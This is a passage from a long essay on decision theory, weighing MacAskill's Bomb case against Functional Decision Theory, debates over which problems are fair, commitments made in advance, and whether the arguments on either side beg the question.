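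The note causes another difficulty if the predictor is supposed to predict which box the agent will actually take and always leaves a truthful note of her prediction. An agent who does the opposite of whatever the note predicts would then prove her wrong every time. Commenters under both defences noticed that this is incompatible with an error rate of 10⁻²⁴. According to one commenter's calculation under the 2025 post, the predictor could leave such notes in at most one case in a trillion trillion, because otherwise contrary agents would make her wrong too often.

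The solution is for the predictor to predict only what the agent would do if she saw a bomb in Left and a note giving the prediction as Right. A contrary agent would take Left in that situation, so the predictor leaves Left empty and writes a different note. The agent then takes Right and pays $100, but the prediction about the bomb situation is still correct. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem avoids the difficulty in the same way, because its predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing two full boxes. When the prediction is limited in this way, the predictor can be equally reliable about all four policies, and Bomb is a consistent and fair problem.

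If the agent is unsure only whether the simulation saw a bomb or an empty box, FDT still recommends Left unless she is almost certain that the box was empty. Whichever it saw, an agent who would take Left finds a bomb only if the predictor errs, so her expected loss from taking Left is almost zero, while taking Right costs her $100 if the simulation saw a bomb.

FDT's recommendation could change if the bomb might be there for some other reason, such as the predictor putting one in Left for everyone. If death is valued as a $1,000,000 loss, a 0.01% chance of this would cost an agent who takes Left about $100 on average, as much as taking Right. If the chance were any higher, FDT would recommend Right. Real people would find it hard to be that sure that a stranger's bomb wasn't there for some other reason, but MacAskill asks us to take the predictor's methods and error rate as given.

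## Whether the problem starts before the prediction or at the boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair only if the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand", but they don't say where a dilemma begins. If the dilemma is the whole setup of Bomb, it begins before the prediction. But MacAskill asks what the agent should do once she has read the note and seen the bomb, and we can treat that choice as a problem in its own right.

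### Two fair problems with different winners

At the moment of choice, there is a bomb in Left. Whatever their reasons, anyone who takes Left burns to death, which the agent considers as bad as losing D, and anyone who takes Right pays $100 and lives. The problem therefore passes the same-policy test, and the agent's beliefs are accurate too. FDT loses this problem because its followers take Left and lose D, while followers of CDT and EDT take Right and lose $100.

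If the problem starts before the prediction, FDT wins, because on average people who would take Left lose almost nothing and people who would take Right lose nearly $100. The problem that starts at the boxes is also fair but has a different winner, so fairness alone can't settle whether Bomb counts against FDT.

FDT loses at the moment of choice only because the agent knows how she got there. If someone showed her a bomb in one box and charged $100 for the other, with no predictor involved, FDT would recommend Right. Abram Demski, who defends FDT, pointed this out in comments on a draft of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, writing that CDT and EDT treat the choices with and without a predictor as the same problem, while FDT treats them as radically different. To a critic, this difference in treatment is what is wrong with FDT, because the history doesn't change what can happen to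 the agent now.

### How agents get into the problem

Demski starts a decision problem at its "construction", a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it. He says nobody should state a problem without one, and he judges agents by how well they deal with the construction. In Bomb, the construction includes the simulation, the prediction and the error rate, so we have to count all the cases in which someone who would take Left finds it empty. Demski thinks MacAskill's own description gives us reason to count these cases, because it implies that things could have turned out differently.

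His rule also shows why MacAskill needs a predictor who can make mistakes. If she were perfect, nobody who would take Left could see a bomb there, so the problem couldn't be set up for followers of FDT. Demski thinks it can be a merit of a theory that its followers can't get into a bad situation. A reader of Schwarz's blog defended FDT with a similar argument. The reader said that with infallible predictors, the situations in which FDT does worse than CDT are impossible, unless someone punishes FDT's followers as such. The reader added that such situations are possible when predictors are fallible, but less likely than those in which FDT does better. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind, so his cases could happen.

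Demski also describes the disagreement in terms of decision trees. FDT recommends the strategy with the highest average payoff over the whole tree. CDT in effect also requires the strategy to be best from each later point onwards, which game theorists call subgame optimality. No strategy in Bomb meets both standards, because taking Left on seeing the bomb does best over the whole tree, but taking Right does best from the point where the real agent sees it.

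Demski compares a follower of FDT who complains about finding a bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. The bet was still a good one. But the gambler, like Vaniver's plane passengers, chose before he knew what would happen.

Vaniver gives another example that avoids this weakness. A good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin, in which she can win $2 or lose $1. If she wins, the predictor pays only if it predicts that she would have paid after losing. She calls heads and the coin lands tails. She can now pay the dollar or back out, and her choice won't affect the rest of her life. Someone who would pay gains 50 cents on average per bet, and someone who would back out gains nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, MacAskill's principle that an agent who is certain of the results should choose the option with the best result, she should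 keep her dollar. Vaniver objects that the principle stops her from cooperating with herself across different ways the coin might have landed.

This case is a much closer parallel to Bomb, because the agent has already seen the coin. It is also easier to accept, because she loses only a dollar and many people would feel that they ought to honour a bet. Under FDT, an agent considers everything connected with an act, not only its effects. Vaniver concedes that this step needs justifying, and that the case for it hasn't been "as compelling as I'd like it to be".

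### What the agent can still choose

Schwarz argues the opposite with the example of a $1 blackmail payment. FDT tells the agent to refuse because people who refuse rarely receive a threat, and Schwarz asks how that is even relevant. The agent is already facing blackmail, and avoiding it "isn't on the table". Similarly, the agent in Bomb might wish that Left were empty, but she can't choose an empty Left now.

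In a later comment, Schwarz suggested testing theories across a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on this test than selfish followers of FDT. He agrees that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but doubts that comparing these averages is the right way to find the correct theory. He also admits that he can't prove his own test is better. Because his test starts every problem at the moment of choice and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, as CDT does, CDT's success on it is unsurprising.

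Demski had told MacAskill that FDT is supposed to maximise expected utility according to the prior, meaning the probabilities that apply before the agent observes anything. MacAskill objects with the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He says she should choose avocado according to her prior, which is plainly wrong.

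Demski answers that we should use the prior to evaluate policies, and that a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. Suppose that before tasting, she thought there was a 70% chance that she would prefer avocado, and that she gets 10 units of enjoyment from the sandwich she prefers and 4 from the other. Always choosing avocado is worth 8.2 units on average, while choosing whichever she turns out to prefer is worth 10. So the best policy by her prior is to eat the hummus if she finds that she prefers it.

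This is a good answer to the example, and it also shows what is unusual about Bomb. What she would do if she preferred hummus doesn't affect what happens if she prefers avocado, so once she has tasted both and prefers avocado, she can ignore the hummus case. In Bomb, what the agent would do on seeing a bomb affects how likely the agent is to see one, and the best policy no longer matches the best act after looking.

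### An experiment at the boxes

Suppose an experimenter wants to compare the theories only among people who see the note and the bomb. If she waits for the predictor to make real errors, she will hardly ever find a follower of FDT in that group. Almost everyone who sees the note takes Right, so she has almost nobody to compare them with.

The version with a $1,000 fine and a 5% error rate is more practical. Suppose 1,000 participants would take Left if they saw the fine, and another 1,000 would take Right. Everyone who finds Left empty takes it for free.

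| | Would take Left | Would take Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Number who see the fine | 50 | 950 |
| Average loss among those who see it | $1,000 | $100 |
| Average loss among all participants | $50 | $95 |

A defender of FDT will use the last row, and a critic will use the row above it. Both rows are correct and come from the same experiment, so the experimenter can't decide between them by collecting more data.

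She might try to get more followers of FDT to the boxes by planting a bomb in Left for everyone. If she still tells them that the bomb depends on a nearly perfect prediction, they will take Left and burn. But this is false, so the experiment fails the requirement of accurate beliefs. If she tells them the truth, FDT recommends Right and they all survive.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a reply to the hostile post of June 2026, explains that defenders of FDT exclude deception because any theory can win if someone tells the right lie. The reply pairs Newcomb's Revenge, in which two-boxers in the original problem get an extra million, with "Newcomb's Apology", in which one-boxers get it instead. In both cases, the simulated agent believes that only the original problem is at stake. In the Apology, a follower of FDT gets $1,001,000 and a follower of CDT gets $1,000, the reverse of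 the Revenge. The reply concludes that such cases cancel out, but this assumes that they deserve equal weight.

But the experimenter can plant some bombs without lying. Suppose she truthfully tells everyone that she will put a bomb in Left in one trial out of 20,000, regardless of the prediction. If death counts as a $1,000,000 loss, someone who would take Left loses $50 on average, and someone who would take Right loses about $100. FDT still recommends Left, and the experimenter can expect one death for every 20,000 followers of FDT. Every participant has accurate beliefs and faces the same rules.

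The experimenter can't make such deaths common without changing FDT's advice. With death valued at $1,000,000, FDT recommends Right once the chance of finding a bomb rises above 0.01%. So if she tells participants the true odds, no more than about one in 10,000 of FDT's followers can burn, however she designs the experiment. This limit is a real point in FDT's favour.

Followers of functional decision theory may do better on average, but that doesn't show that the unlucky follower who sees the bomb in Left should take Left. A critic needs only one real error, and MacAskill's case describes one. His objection is about what that person should do, so it doesn't depend on an average over many people. He also doesn't need an experiment to find out what would happen with each box, because the agent can see the bomb and knows the price of Right.

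### What fixes the starting point

We could also start Bomb after the predictor has made her error but before the agent sees the boxes. An agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb will then find one there and lose D, while an agent who would take Right on seeing a bomb will find Left empty and take it for free.

| Starting point | Loss if she would take Left | Loss if she would take Right | Better policy |
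| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the prediction | Almost nothing on average | About $100 on average | Left |
| After the error, before she looks | D | $0 | Right |
| When she has seen the bomb | D | $100 | Right |

The problem passes the same-policy test from each starting point. The middle row also shows that evaluating policies instead of acts justifies taking Left only if one evaluates them from before the error. A follower of FDT who is sure she will take Left can work out that the predictor must have erred about her, but under FDT she should still choose as though such an error were almost certain not to happen.

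Vaniver says that followers of FDT do well from the "natural" starting point, but not from every possible one. Demski's rule is more precise, but it doesn't say how far back a construction goes. A construction could begin before anyone selected the agent for the game, or include a demon who might use the agent's choice to fill a box in another problem. MacAskill complains that if we judged agents by how they fare in possible worlds other than their own, CDT and EDT could also do well, depending on which worlds we counted.

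Starting the problem at the boxes assumes a view of what the agent is choosing, even though it seems less arbitrary because that is when she acts. According to causal decision theory, she chooses an act whose effects all lie in the future, whereas according to FDT, she chooses the output of a function that the predictor's simulation also computed. If FDT is right about this, starting at the boxes leaves out part of what her choice determines.

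If the simulated agent saw the same bomb and note, the real agent may not know whether she is real or simulated. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argued that she should still take Right if she cares only about what happens to herself, whichever she is. If she is simulated, the simulation ends as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't affect her. If she is real, taking Left burns her. The commenter said that updateless decision theory can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it values whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me".

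Another commenter replied that such a person would still want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The first agreed but pointed out that she hadn't, and both accepted that taking Right would then be rational. MacAskill doesn't say whether his agent is selfish in this way, but many readers probably imagine that she is, which may explain some of the resistance to FDT's advice.

Wells's requirement of equal opportunities favours starting the problem at the boxes. If it starts before the prediction, people who would take Left nearly always find it empty, while people who would take Right nearly always find a bomb in Left. Nothing they do at the boxes causes this difference, so by Wells's standard FDT's followers save their $100 because they had better opportunities. At the boxes, everyone has the same two options, so the comparison is fair and FDT loses.

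But to compare people with equal options at the boxes, we have to select people with very unequal luck. The follower of FDT is there because the predictor made a one in a trillion trillion error, while the follower of CDT is there because the predictor was right, as usual. Before the prediction, both faced the same rules and the same error rate. A defender of FDT can say that this was their equal opportunity, and that they got different boxes because of what they were going to do. Wells would reject this because he judges opportunities by what an agent can cause, so his condition isn't a neutral way to choose the starting point.

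### Commitments made in advance

Nearly everyone agrees that an agent who accepts tiny risks of death in ordinary life should, if she can, bind herself before the prediction to take Left. In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* built on this agreement by proposing that defenders of FDT and similar theories could present them as accounts of which commitments are worth making, instead of claiming that taking Left is the rational act. An agent would make one "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. On seeing the bomb, she would regard taking Left as irrational but take it anyway, out of something like loyalty to her past self.

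Under the proposal, decision theory would cover which act is rational at the boxes, and commitment theory would cover how an agent should bind herself before she gets there. Schwarz had drawn a similar distinction in discussing Newcomb's problem. He says that an agent who has really bound herself no longer decides anything at the boxes, but carries out her plan like an automaton. He is willing to grant that an ideally rational agent would bind herself to one-boxing if she knew about the problem before the prediction, but he denies that she could rationally decide to one-box at the boxes.

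MacAskill doesn't say that his agent knew about the predictor in advance, so she would need to have already committed herself to how she would act in situations she had never heard of, as the great commitment requires. Schwarz objects to making a general commitment of this kind for Newcomb's problem, because someone disposed to one-box in general loses a million in Newcomb's Revenge. The great commitment is more flexible, because it can allow for the chance of meeting Newcomb's Revenge. But if she hasn't made that commitment, or can't keep it with a bomb in front of her, she still has to decide what to do.

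One reader of the proposal thought that FDT aims to keep its followers out of bad situations, and that an agent who finds herself in one anyway should obviously stop following it. This reader thought the best argument for continuing to follow it was that she might be the simulation. A supporter of FDT replied that this argument helps people's intuitions but doesn't explain what to do if the situation is real, and that FDT's supporters need to answer that question.

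A commenter whom the post's author addresses as Wei had the opposite worry. Wei didn't want to concede the word "rational" to the critics before ruling out a more elegant account, on which agents should always do what is rational. The author largely agreed and doesn't believe that the commitment framing ultimately works, but meant it to help the two sides agree on smaller claims first.

Philosophers debate whether resoluteness, or sticking to a plan one would now prefer to abandon, can be rational. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that it can. Some concern when it is rational not to reconsider a decision. Others hold that it can be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to an act that goes against one's preferences. If an argument of this kind succeeds in Bomb, taking Left could be rational after all, and there would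 be no need to divide the subject in two.

### Earlier and later selves

*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, an essay defending FDT, argues that an agent who always takes the perspective of the moment pays for it elsewhere. It adapts a case by the philosopher Jack Spencer, in which a very reliable predictor has filled two of three boxes:

- Box 3 always contains $40.
- If the predictor expected the agent to take Box 3, Boxes 1 and 2 contain $50 each.
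- If the predictor expected her to take Box 1 or Box 2, that box is empty and the other contains $100.

Boxes 1 and 2 always contain $100 between them, so whatever a follower of CDT believes about the prediction, she gives at least one of them an expected value of $50 or more. She takes one of these two boxes, and it is nearly always empty.

Now suppose she must first choose between two rooms. Room 1 gives her $10. In Room 2 she faces the three boxes, and the predictor makes the prediction only after she has entered. She knows that she would choose an empty box in Room 2, so she takes the $10, although she could have taken $40 for certain in Room 2. The essay also has a version for people who are impressed by Bomb. In it, a follower of CDT always chooses a room where she burns to death over one where she could have had a cookie, while a follower of FDT in Bomb almost never burns.

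The essay uses this case to show that five plausible principles can't all be true. Two of them, about the structure of preferences, it takes for granted. Each of the three main theories gives up one of the others:

- EDT gives up the principle that if one act would be at least as good as another whatever the agent learned about some fact she can't affect, and sometimes better, she should prefer it before she learns anything.
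- CDT gives up the principle that she shouldn't choose something that forces a worse outcome on her than one she could have secured by another route.
- FDT gives up the principle that if she is certain what each of two acts will bring, she should prefer the one with the better outcome. This is close to Guaranteed Payoffs.

According to the essay, followers of CDT and EDT get into trouble because they treat their future selves as separate people whose choices they have to plan around. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the earlier self wants to take one box, and the later self wants the extra $1,000. The essay argues that there is no reason for the later self's preference to win automatically, since both selves are the same person. It argues for the earlier self's preference because following it makes the agent better off in general, while the later self's choice merely feels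 rational.

The two rooms show that starting afresh at every moment has disadvantages, even for someone with no sympathy for FDT. The argument for the earlier self is less convincing, because "better off in general" means better off over the whole setup, and a critic at the boxes doesn't accept that measure. The essay also compares Bomb to a bet on a coin that, unknown to the bettor, will land tails. Nobody would criticise the bettor for accepting good odds, but she doesn't know how the coin will land, whereas the agent in Bomb has, in effect, already seen the tails.

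The essay acknowledges that one could reject Guaranteed Payoffs without accepting FDT. The philosopher David Gauthier thinks it is rational to abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave you worse off than if you had never made it. On this view, someone who has committed to leaving the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem should still leave it when she sees the million, because without her commitment she would probably have found the box empty. In Bomb she should take Right, because keeping a commitment to Left would kill her, and without it she would have lost only $100. This agrees with most people's intuitions about both cases. But the predictor in Bomb can foresee that she will abandon her commitment when she sees the bomb, so it will almost certainly put one in Left, and she will pay $100 like a follower of CDT.

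## Whether the restriction begs the question

An argument begs the question if it relies on a premise that people would accept only if they already accepted the conclusion. It may still be valid, and its premises may even be true, but it gives an opponent no reason to change her mind. Critics make this complaint about the argument for FDT from fair problems, which runs as follows:

1. The better decision theory is the one whose followers do at least as well as anyone else in every fair problem.
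2. In every fair problem, followers of FDT do at least as well as followers of CDT and EDT.
3. FDT is therefore better than CDT and EDT.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares can't define the class of fair problems or say why it is interesting. If he is right, nobody can check premise 2, and premise 1 has no support. Schwarz attacks premise 1 by arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares have fitted the class to FDT. MacAskill also attacks premise 2 by arguing that CDT and EDT each have their own account of doing well.

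### Defining the class

If nobody can say which problems are fair, a defender of FDT could dismiss any problem that its followers lose as unfair. Abram Demski, who defends the theory, concedes in his comments on MacAskill's draft that Yudkowsky and Soares "dropped the ball" here. He says some of the vagueness was deliberate, because FDT was meant as an umbrella term for several similar theories. But he also says Yudkowsky and Soares could have described a simple setting in which fairness has a rigorous definition.

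Demski interprets "FDT does better" as the claim that FDT is supposed to pick the best policy in a single-player decision tree, which can't represent an unfair problem. He mostly doesn't endorse the claim where FDT doesn't pick that policy.

The definition in terms of trees also handles the game in which Fiona loses to a copy of herself. When Fiona plays, her choice and the copy's belong to the same information set, so she must press the same button as the copy, but when Carl plays, the copy's choice is fixed. No single tree describes the game for both of them, so on this definition Carl hasn't outperformed Fiona on the same problem.

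This meets the demand for a definition but makes premise 2 nearly trivial, because any theory that picks the best policy in every tree does at least as well in trees as its rivals. The argument then depends on premise 1, and MacAskill asked why anyone should care about the class.

The restriction to fair problems has a reasonable defence. A decision theory gives advice about what to do, so we should test it where what people do determines how they fare. If a vandal slashes the tyres of one driving instructor's pupils, their failed tests are no evidence of how well he teaches. This justifies ignoring problems that punish people for their theory. But it doesn't settle whether "what people do" means their acts or their policies, and CDT and FDT disagree about cases where the best policy requires an act that isn't the best one considered by itself.

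### Whether the class suits FDT

The result of the comparison changes with the class of problems.

| What the comparison requires | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Payoffs depend only on the act performed | CDT, EDT and FDT recommend the same act |
| People with the same policy face the same chances, counted from before any prediction | FDT wins Bomb and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem |
| People have the same options in front of them when they choose | FDT loses both |

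Schwarz sees no "independent, non-question-begging criterion" by which FDT always does best. He points out that if fairness requires the outcome to depend on behaviour in the evidential sense, EDT will often outperform FDT, and EDT's followers will say that this is the right standard of fairness.

Defenders of FDT can reply that they define the class of fair problems without mentioning any theory, and that Newcomb's predictor ignores an agent's reasons. The class also includes many ordinary problems that every theory handles well, so they haven't just collected the cases in which FDT wins.

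The critic can accept all of this and still object. By the time a follower of CDT reaches the boxes, any influence her policy had on the predictor is in the past. To her, the predictor rewarded a fact about her past, just as someone would who scanned her brain and rewarded her for her decision theory. She sees no reason why payoffs that depend on her policy should count as fair when payoffs that depend on her procedure don't.

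Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a physical agent in a deterministic world can perform only one act, yet CDT requires her to imagine performing others. FDT likewise requires her to imagine a function giving a different output, although a function can give only one output for a given input. They conclude that any principled objection to the idea that Fiona, who follows FDT, controls her function's output would also show that Carl, who follows CDT, doesn't control his act.

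This is a good answer to someone who calls Fiona deluded about what she controls. It doesn't help much with the boxes, because a critic can grant that Fiona controls her function's output and still hold the contents of a box fixed when asking what would happen if Fiona chose differently. Schwarz also denies that CDT involves anything impossible here, because when he considers what would happen if you took one box, he imagines a situation in which your decision function outputs one-boxing.

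Problems whose payoffs depend on an agent's policy belong in a test of decision theories if the agent settles her policy by choosing. FDT implies that she does, and CDT denies it. So if premise 1 is about these problems, it begs the question against a follower of CDT.

### Punished followers

The hostile post of June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, attacks the claim that FDT's followers get the most utility. Its author gives several examples in which they don't:

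- Academic philosophers think people who adopt FDT are silly, which makes those people sad.
- The author enjoys arguing with FDT's supporters and would lose this pleasure by joining them.
- A government tortures everyone who thinks FDT is the right theory.
- A predictor gives $1,000,000 to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and nothing to people who would take one.

A reader on LessWrong replied that one can make the followers of any theory do badly by imagining a powerful being who murders them and makes everyone else rich. FDT's defenders therefore call such problems unfair and claim only that FDT wins fair ones.

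The author had expected this answer and wrote that "Newcomb's problem is also unfair in precisely this way", since it ties a person's money to her judgments about a decision problem. But a follower of FDT can do nothing to escape a government that can detect what she believes, whereas anyone can get the million in Newcomb's problem by being disposed to take one box. If the government instead goes by what people say, the problem becomes fair, and FDT recommends keeping quiet. The same goes for the philosophers. The predictor with the $1,000,000 rewards people for what they would do in a different problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly exclude.

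The reader's reply works against these examples but not against Bomb, which punishes nobody for following FDT. It also doesn't answer the author's main objection. If defenders narrow their claim to the utility that depends on an agent's decision algorithm, a follower of CDT can say that CDT gets the most utility causally, and a follower of EDT can say that EDT gets the most evidentially. The author thinks each side would only be praising its theory by that theory's own standard.

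### Measuring success

MacAskill raised the same objection to premise 2 in 2019. He agrees with something like the spirit of judging theories by the utility they achieve, but he finds several measures in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, including average winnings over repeated trials, winnings "in practice", and winnings in possible worlds other than the agent's own. He also points out that a follower of CDT believes that two-boxing has the higher expected utility. Followers of EDT likewise think their own choice has the higher expected utility in the smoking lesion problem. (MacAskill writes that they would smoke, but the standard view, and the one his argument needs, is that they would refrain.)

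If "does at least as well" in premise 2 means having a higher expected utility as FDT calculates it, the premise begs the question. Defenders of FDT can avoid this by measuring performance in money instead. Two-boxers accept that one-boxers leave richer on average, but they deny that this shows who chose well. Premise 2 can then be a neutral claim about average winnings, but premise 1 becomes the claim that the better theory is the one with the higher average winnings, which followers of CDT reject.

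The June 2026 post raises doubts about whether FDT wins even on a plain count. According to the post, followers of EDT are less likely to smoke in the smoking lesion problem and so have better health on average. We can check this with Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, in which smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and people without it get cancer 1% of the time. If half the followers of each theory have the lesion, half of each group get cancer. The followers of EDT, who refrain, then average $500,000, while the followers of CDT and FDT, who smoke, average $501,000.

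For the author to be right, the lesion would have to be rarer among followers of EDT. If only 40% of them had it, they would average $598,000. But refraining would not cause this advantage, and people who refrained out of habit would not share it if they had the lesion as often as the rest of the population. The problem would then fail the same-policy test, and FDT's defenders could exclude it for the same reason they exclude the torturing government.

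Another way to count is to have FDT compete directly with other theories, as *FDT in an evolutionary environment* does. The designer of such a contest must choose which problems the competitors meet and how often. A world full of cases like Procreation would favour CDT, and a world full of bets with good predictors would favour FDT. Even if the designer copied the frequencies from real life, the winner would only be the theory that does best in our world, and two-boxers already accept that a world can reward people for choosing badly.

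### The charge of rewarding irrationality

Yudkowsky and Soares accuse their opponents of begging the question too. They say two-boxers can't argue against a new theory by replying that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, because the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is rational.

They are right that nobody could refute FDT by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, since that already assumes one-boxing is irrational. But a two-boxer's usual reason for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed. She brings up the predictor's rewards to explain how she can be right and still end up poor. Her explanation only has to be consistent with the facts to do that, and it is consistent with them.

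FDT's defenders use fairness both to dismiss counterexamples and to argue against rival theories. When a critic describes a government that tortures FDT's followers, they can call the case unfair without assuming that FDT is correct, since they would say the same if the victims followed CDT. They need much more support to infer from FDT's record in fair problems that its rivals are wrong. A two-boxer can attribute her poverty to the way the predictor gives out rewards, just as a defender of FDT can attribute the torture to the government's policy, but neither explanation gives the other side a reason to switch.

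### Which theory each theory would choose

Demski thinks the three theories are less evenly matched than MacAskill suggests. CDT and EDT may each be best by their own standards. But in many of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, followers of either theory who could choose a decision procedure for later problems would choose FDT by those same standards. A follower of FDT would also choose FDT. If this is right, critics can't complain that FDT's defenders use a standard foreign to CDT, since CDT would recommend switching to FDT.

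The claim is true of Newcomb's problem if the follower of CDT can choose her decision theory before the prediction. Switching to FDT would then lead the predictor to expect one-boxing, which would raise her average winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to switch. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, switching can't add money to them and would make her leave $1,000 behind, so under CDT she should not switch.

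CDT therefore recommends a mixed procedure, known as "Son-of-CDT", rather than FDT itself. This procedure takes account of predictions made after the switch and ignores those made before. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* plays down the difference on the grounds that nobody has been predicting our earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. That may be true of real people, but the predictor in Bomb is long dead. If she ran her simulation before the agent first thought about changing theories, CDT recommends against adopting FDT for this problem.

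The simple version of EDT wouldn't always choose FDT either. In the smoking lesion problem, choosing to become someone who smokes may be as strong evidence of the lesion as smoking itself, and a follower of EDT would then avoid both. Demski says only that the switch looks good in "many" of the problems, so he can accept these exceptions. But premise 1 is about every fair problem, and he can't derive it from what CDT and EDT recommend in some of them.

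A reader in the June 2026 exchange raised another difficulty, in response to an FDT defender's case in which people who follow CDT lose out because others can foresee that they will steal. The reader asked why a follower of CDT can bind herself not to steal by adopting FDT, but can't bind herself in any other way. If she can bind herself, she can get the same benefits while still believing CDT, and if she can't, she can't adopt FDT either. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that Fiona, their FDT agent, needs no binding because she works out the best disposition on the spot, even when she first hears of the predictor after the prediction. This would give her higher average winnings, but a follower of CDT doesn't accept average winnings as the test.

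Even if FDT recommends itself, that doesn't show it is correct, because a rule that said "never change how you decide" would also recommend itself and could be terrible in every other respect. Self-approval could at most be a requirement for a correct theory. One reader, who ranks EDT first, FDT second and CDT last, doubted even this and thought it wishful thinking to assume that rationality must be consistent over time. Demski says only that CDT and EDT clearly don't approve of themselves at every level, and he isn't sure that FDT fully does.

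### Good procedures and right acts

MacAskill explains how CDT could recommend another procedure without refuting itself. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which people use to choose. In chess, checkmate determines who wins, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out early, than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, an act utilitarian believes that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but she may do more good by keeping her promises and almost never lying than by calculating the effects of each act.

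CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness for acts, so MacAskill says that FDT is "not playing the same game" if Yudkowsky and Soares are recommending a procedure for agents to run. He adds that no human brain could run any of the three theories from moment to moment. In his view, the best procedure depends on what the world is like, and for us it is a collection of rough rules.

Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange to separate the question of which decision theory is correct from the question of which is best to follow. They expect everyone to agree that it would be great news if a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wants. They ask us to imagine parents hiding decision theory textbooks from their children in case the children learn the "correct" theory and do worse. In ethics, though, a utilitarian parent might sensibly hide a book on utilitarianism from a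 child, because, as MacAskill notes, some people would act worse by utilitarian standards if they learned that utilitarianism was true.

Yudkowsky and Soares mean to assess acts too, since they say that one should refuse to pay the blackmailer "in real life". To get from a good procedure to a right act, they need the additional premise that an act is right if the best procedure recommends it. Rule-consequentialists hold a similar view, judging sets of rules by their results and acts by whether they follow the best rules. Their position is coherent, but it has a well-known difficulty with cases in which breaking the rule would plainly do more good, and Bomb is such a case.

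The additional premise is open to dispute. Suppose someone offers a woman $1,000 to swallow a pill that will make her burn a $10 note the next morning. Taking the pill is sensible because it leaves her $990 better off, but it doesn't follow that burning the note is sensible once she has been paid. A defender of FDT can say that the pill takes the decision away from her, so she isn't choosing to burn the note. Suppose instead that the payer gives her the $1,000 only after predicting that she will burn the note of her own accord. FDT then recommends burning it. A follower of CDT will say that, as with the pill, she should be glad to be the kind of person who burns the note, but burning it still wastes $10.

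MacAskill proposes to keep both judgments. His "Global CDT" uses CDT to assess acts, characters, rules and anything else. On this view, betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act, even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, since others often treat such people better. He denies that this makes any one thing both rational and irrational, because the act of cooperating is irrational while the disposition behind it is rational to have.

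Demski answers that we could also assess an algorithm's output for a given input. If changing that output also changes what a predictor running the same algorithm does, then under Global CDT "Left" should be the best output when the input is the bomb and the note, even though Right is the best act. MacAskill can accept both verdicts, but the agent can take only one box, and he thinks she should follow the verdict about acts.

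According to the commitment proposal, Global CDT has another gap. A predictor might offer someone a bet on a coin whose result was never in doubt, when she already knows she has lost. Being disposed to pay can't earn her anything now, so Global CDT gives her no reason to have that disposition, but FDT can still recommend paying. Global CDT therefore captures much, but not all, of what attracts people to FDT.

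Anyone who wants to build a successful agent also has a practical alternative to FDT. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares about other people. Such an agent would cooperate with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma. If it were also proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, it would refuse blackmail. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that changing what an agent wants avoids the question of how it should pursue what it already wants. That seems right, but it also means that asking which theory is correct is different from asking which agent would do best.

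### What counts as the agent

A writer on LessWrong takes MacAskill's doubt about comparing the theories further, arguing that the theories disagree about what an agent is. FDT in effect treats the agent as an algorithm, which may run in several places, while CDT and EDT, as philosophers usually understand them, treat the agent as one physical person. The writer's main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two people who reason identically. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Carl, who follows CDT, defects because he can't affect his twin's choice, and he gets $1,000. Fiona, who follows FDT, cooperates because her twin computes the same function, and she gets $1,000,000.

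To show why this doesn't settle anything, the writer invents "genetic decision theory", which counts everyone with the same genes as one agent. Its followers cooperate with their identical twins and also do better than Carl. Nobody would take their success as evidence that a person is her genes. The writer thinks we should first decide on independent grounds what an agent is, and only then compare theories that share the same answer.

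Readers objected that followers of the genetic theory would soon end up cooperating with identical twins who reason differently and predictably defect, and would get nothing. Experience can disprove a theory which implies that two people will choose alike. The writer agreed, but pointed out that this tests whether the theory describes the world accurately. Carl could pass this test. He may know that his twin will do what he does, or that the predictor has a copy of him in mind, and still think that this gives him no reason to act differently, because he has no causal influence on either of them.

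Premise 2 can survive this objection if it is only a claim about what people with different policies earn. It is harder to see how those earnings could show that FDT is right about what an agent's choice determines. FDT's defenders need an independent argument for that, and the calculator example that Yudkowsky and Soares use to explain subjunctive dependence is the start of one.

### Whether Bomb begs the question in turn

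MacAskill's use of Bomb has the same form as the argument he criticises:

1. A correct decision theory never tells an agent to choose an outcome that she knows to be worse than another she could have.
2. In Bomb, FDT tells the agent to do this.
3. FDT is therefore incorrect.

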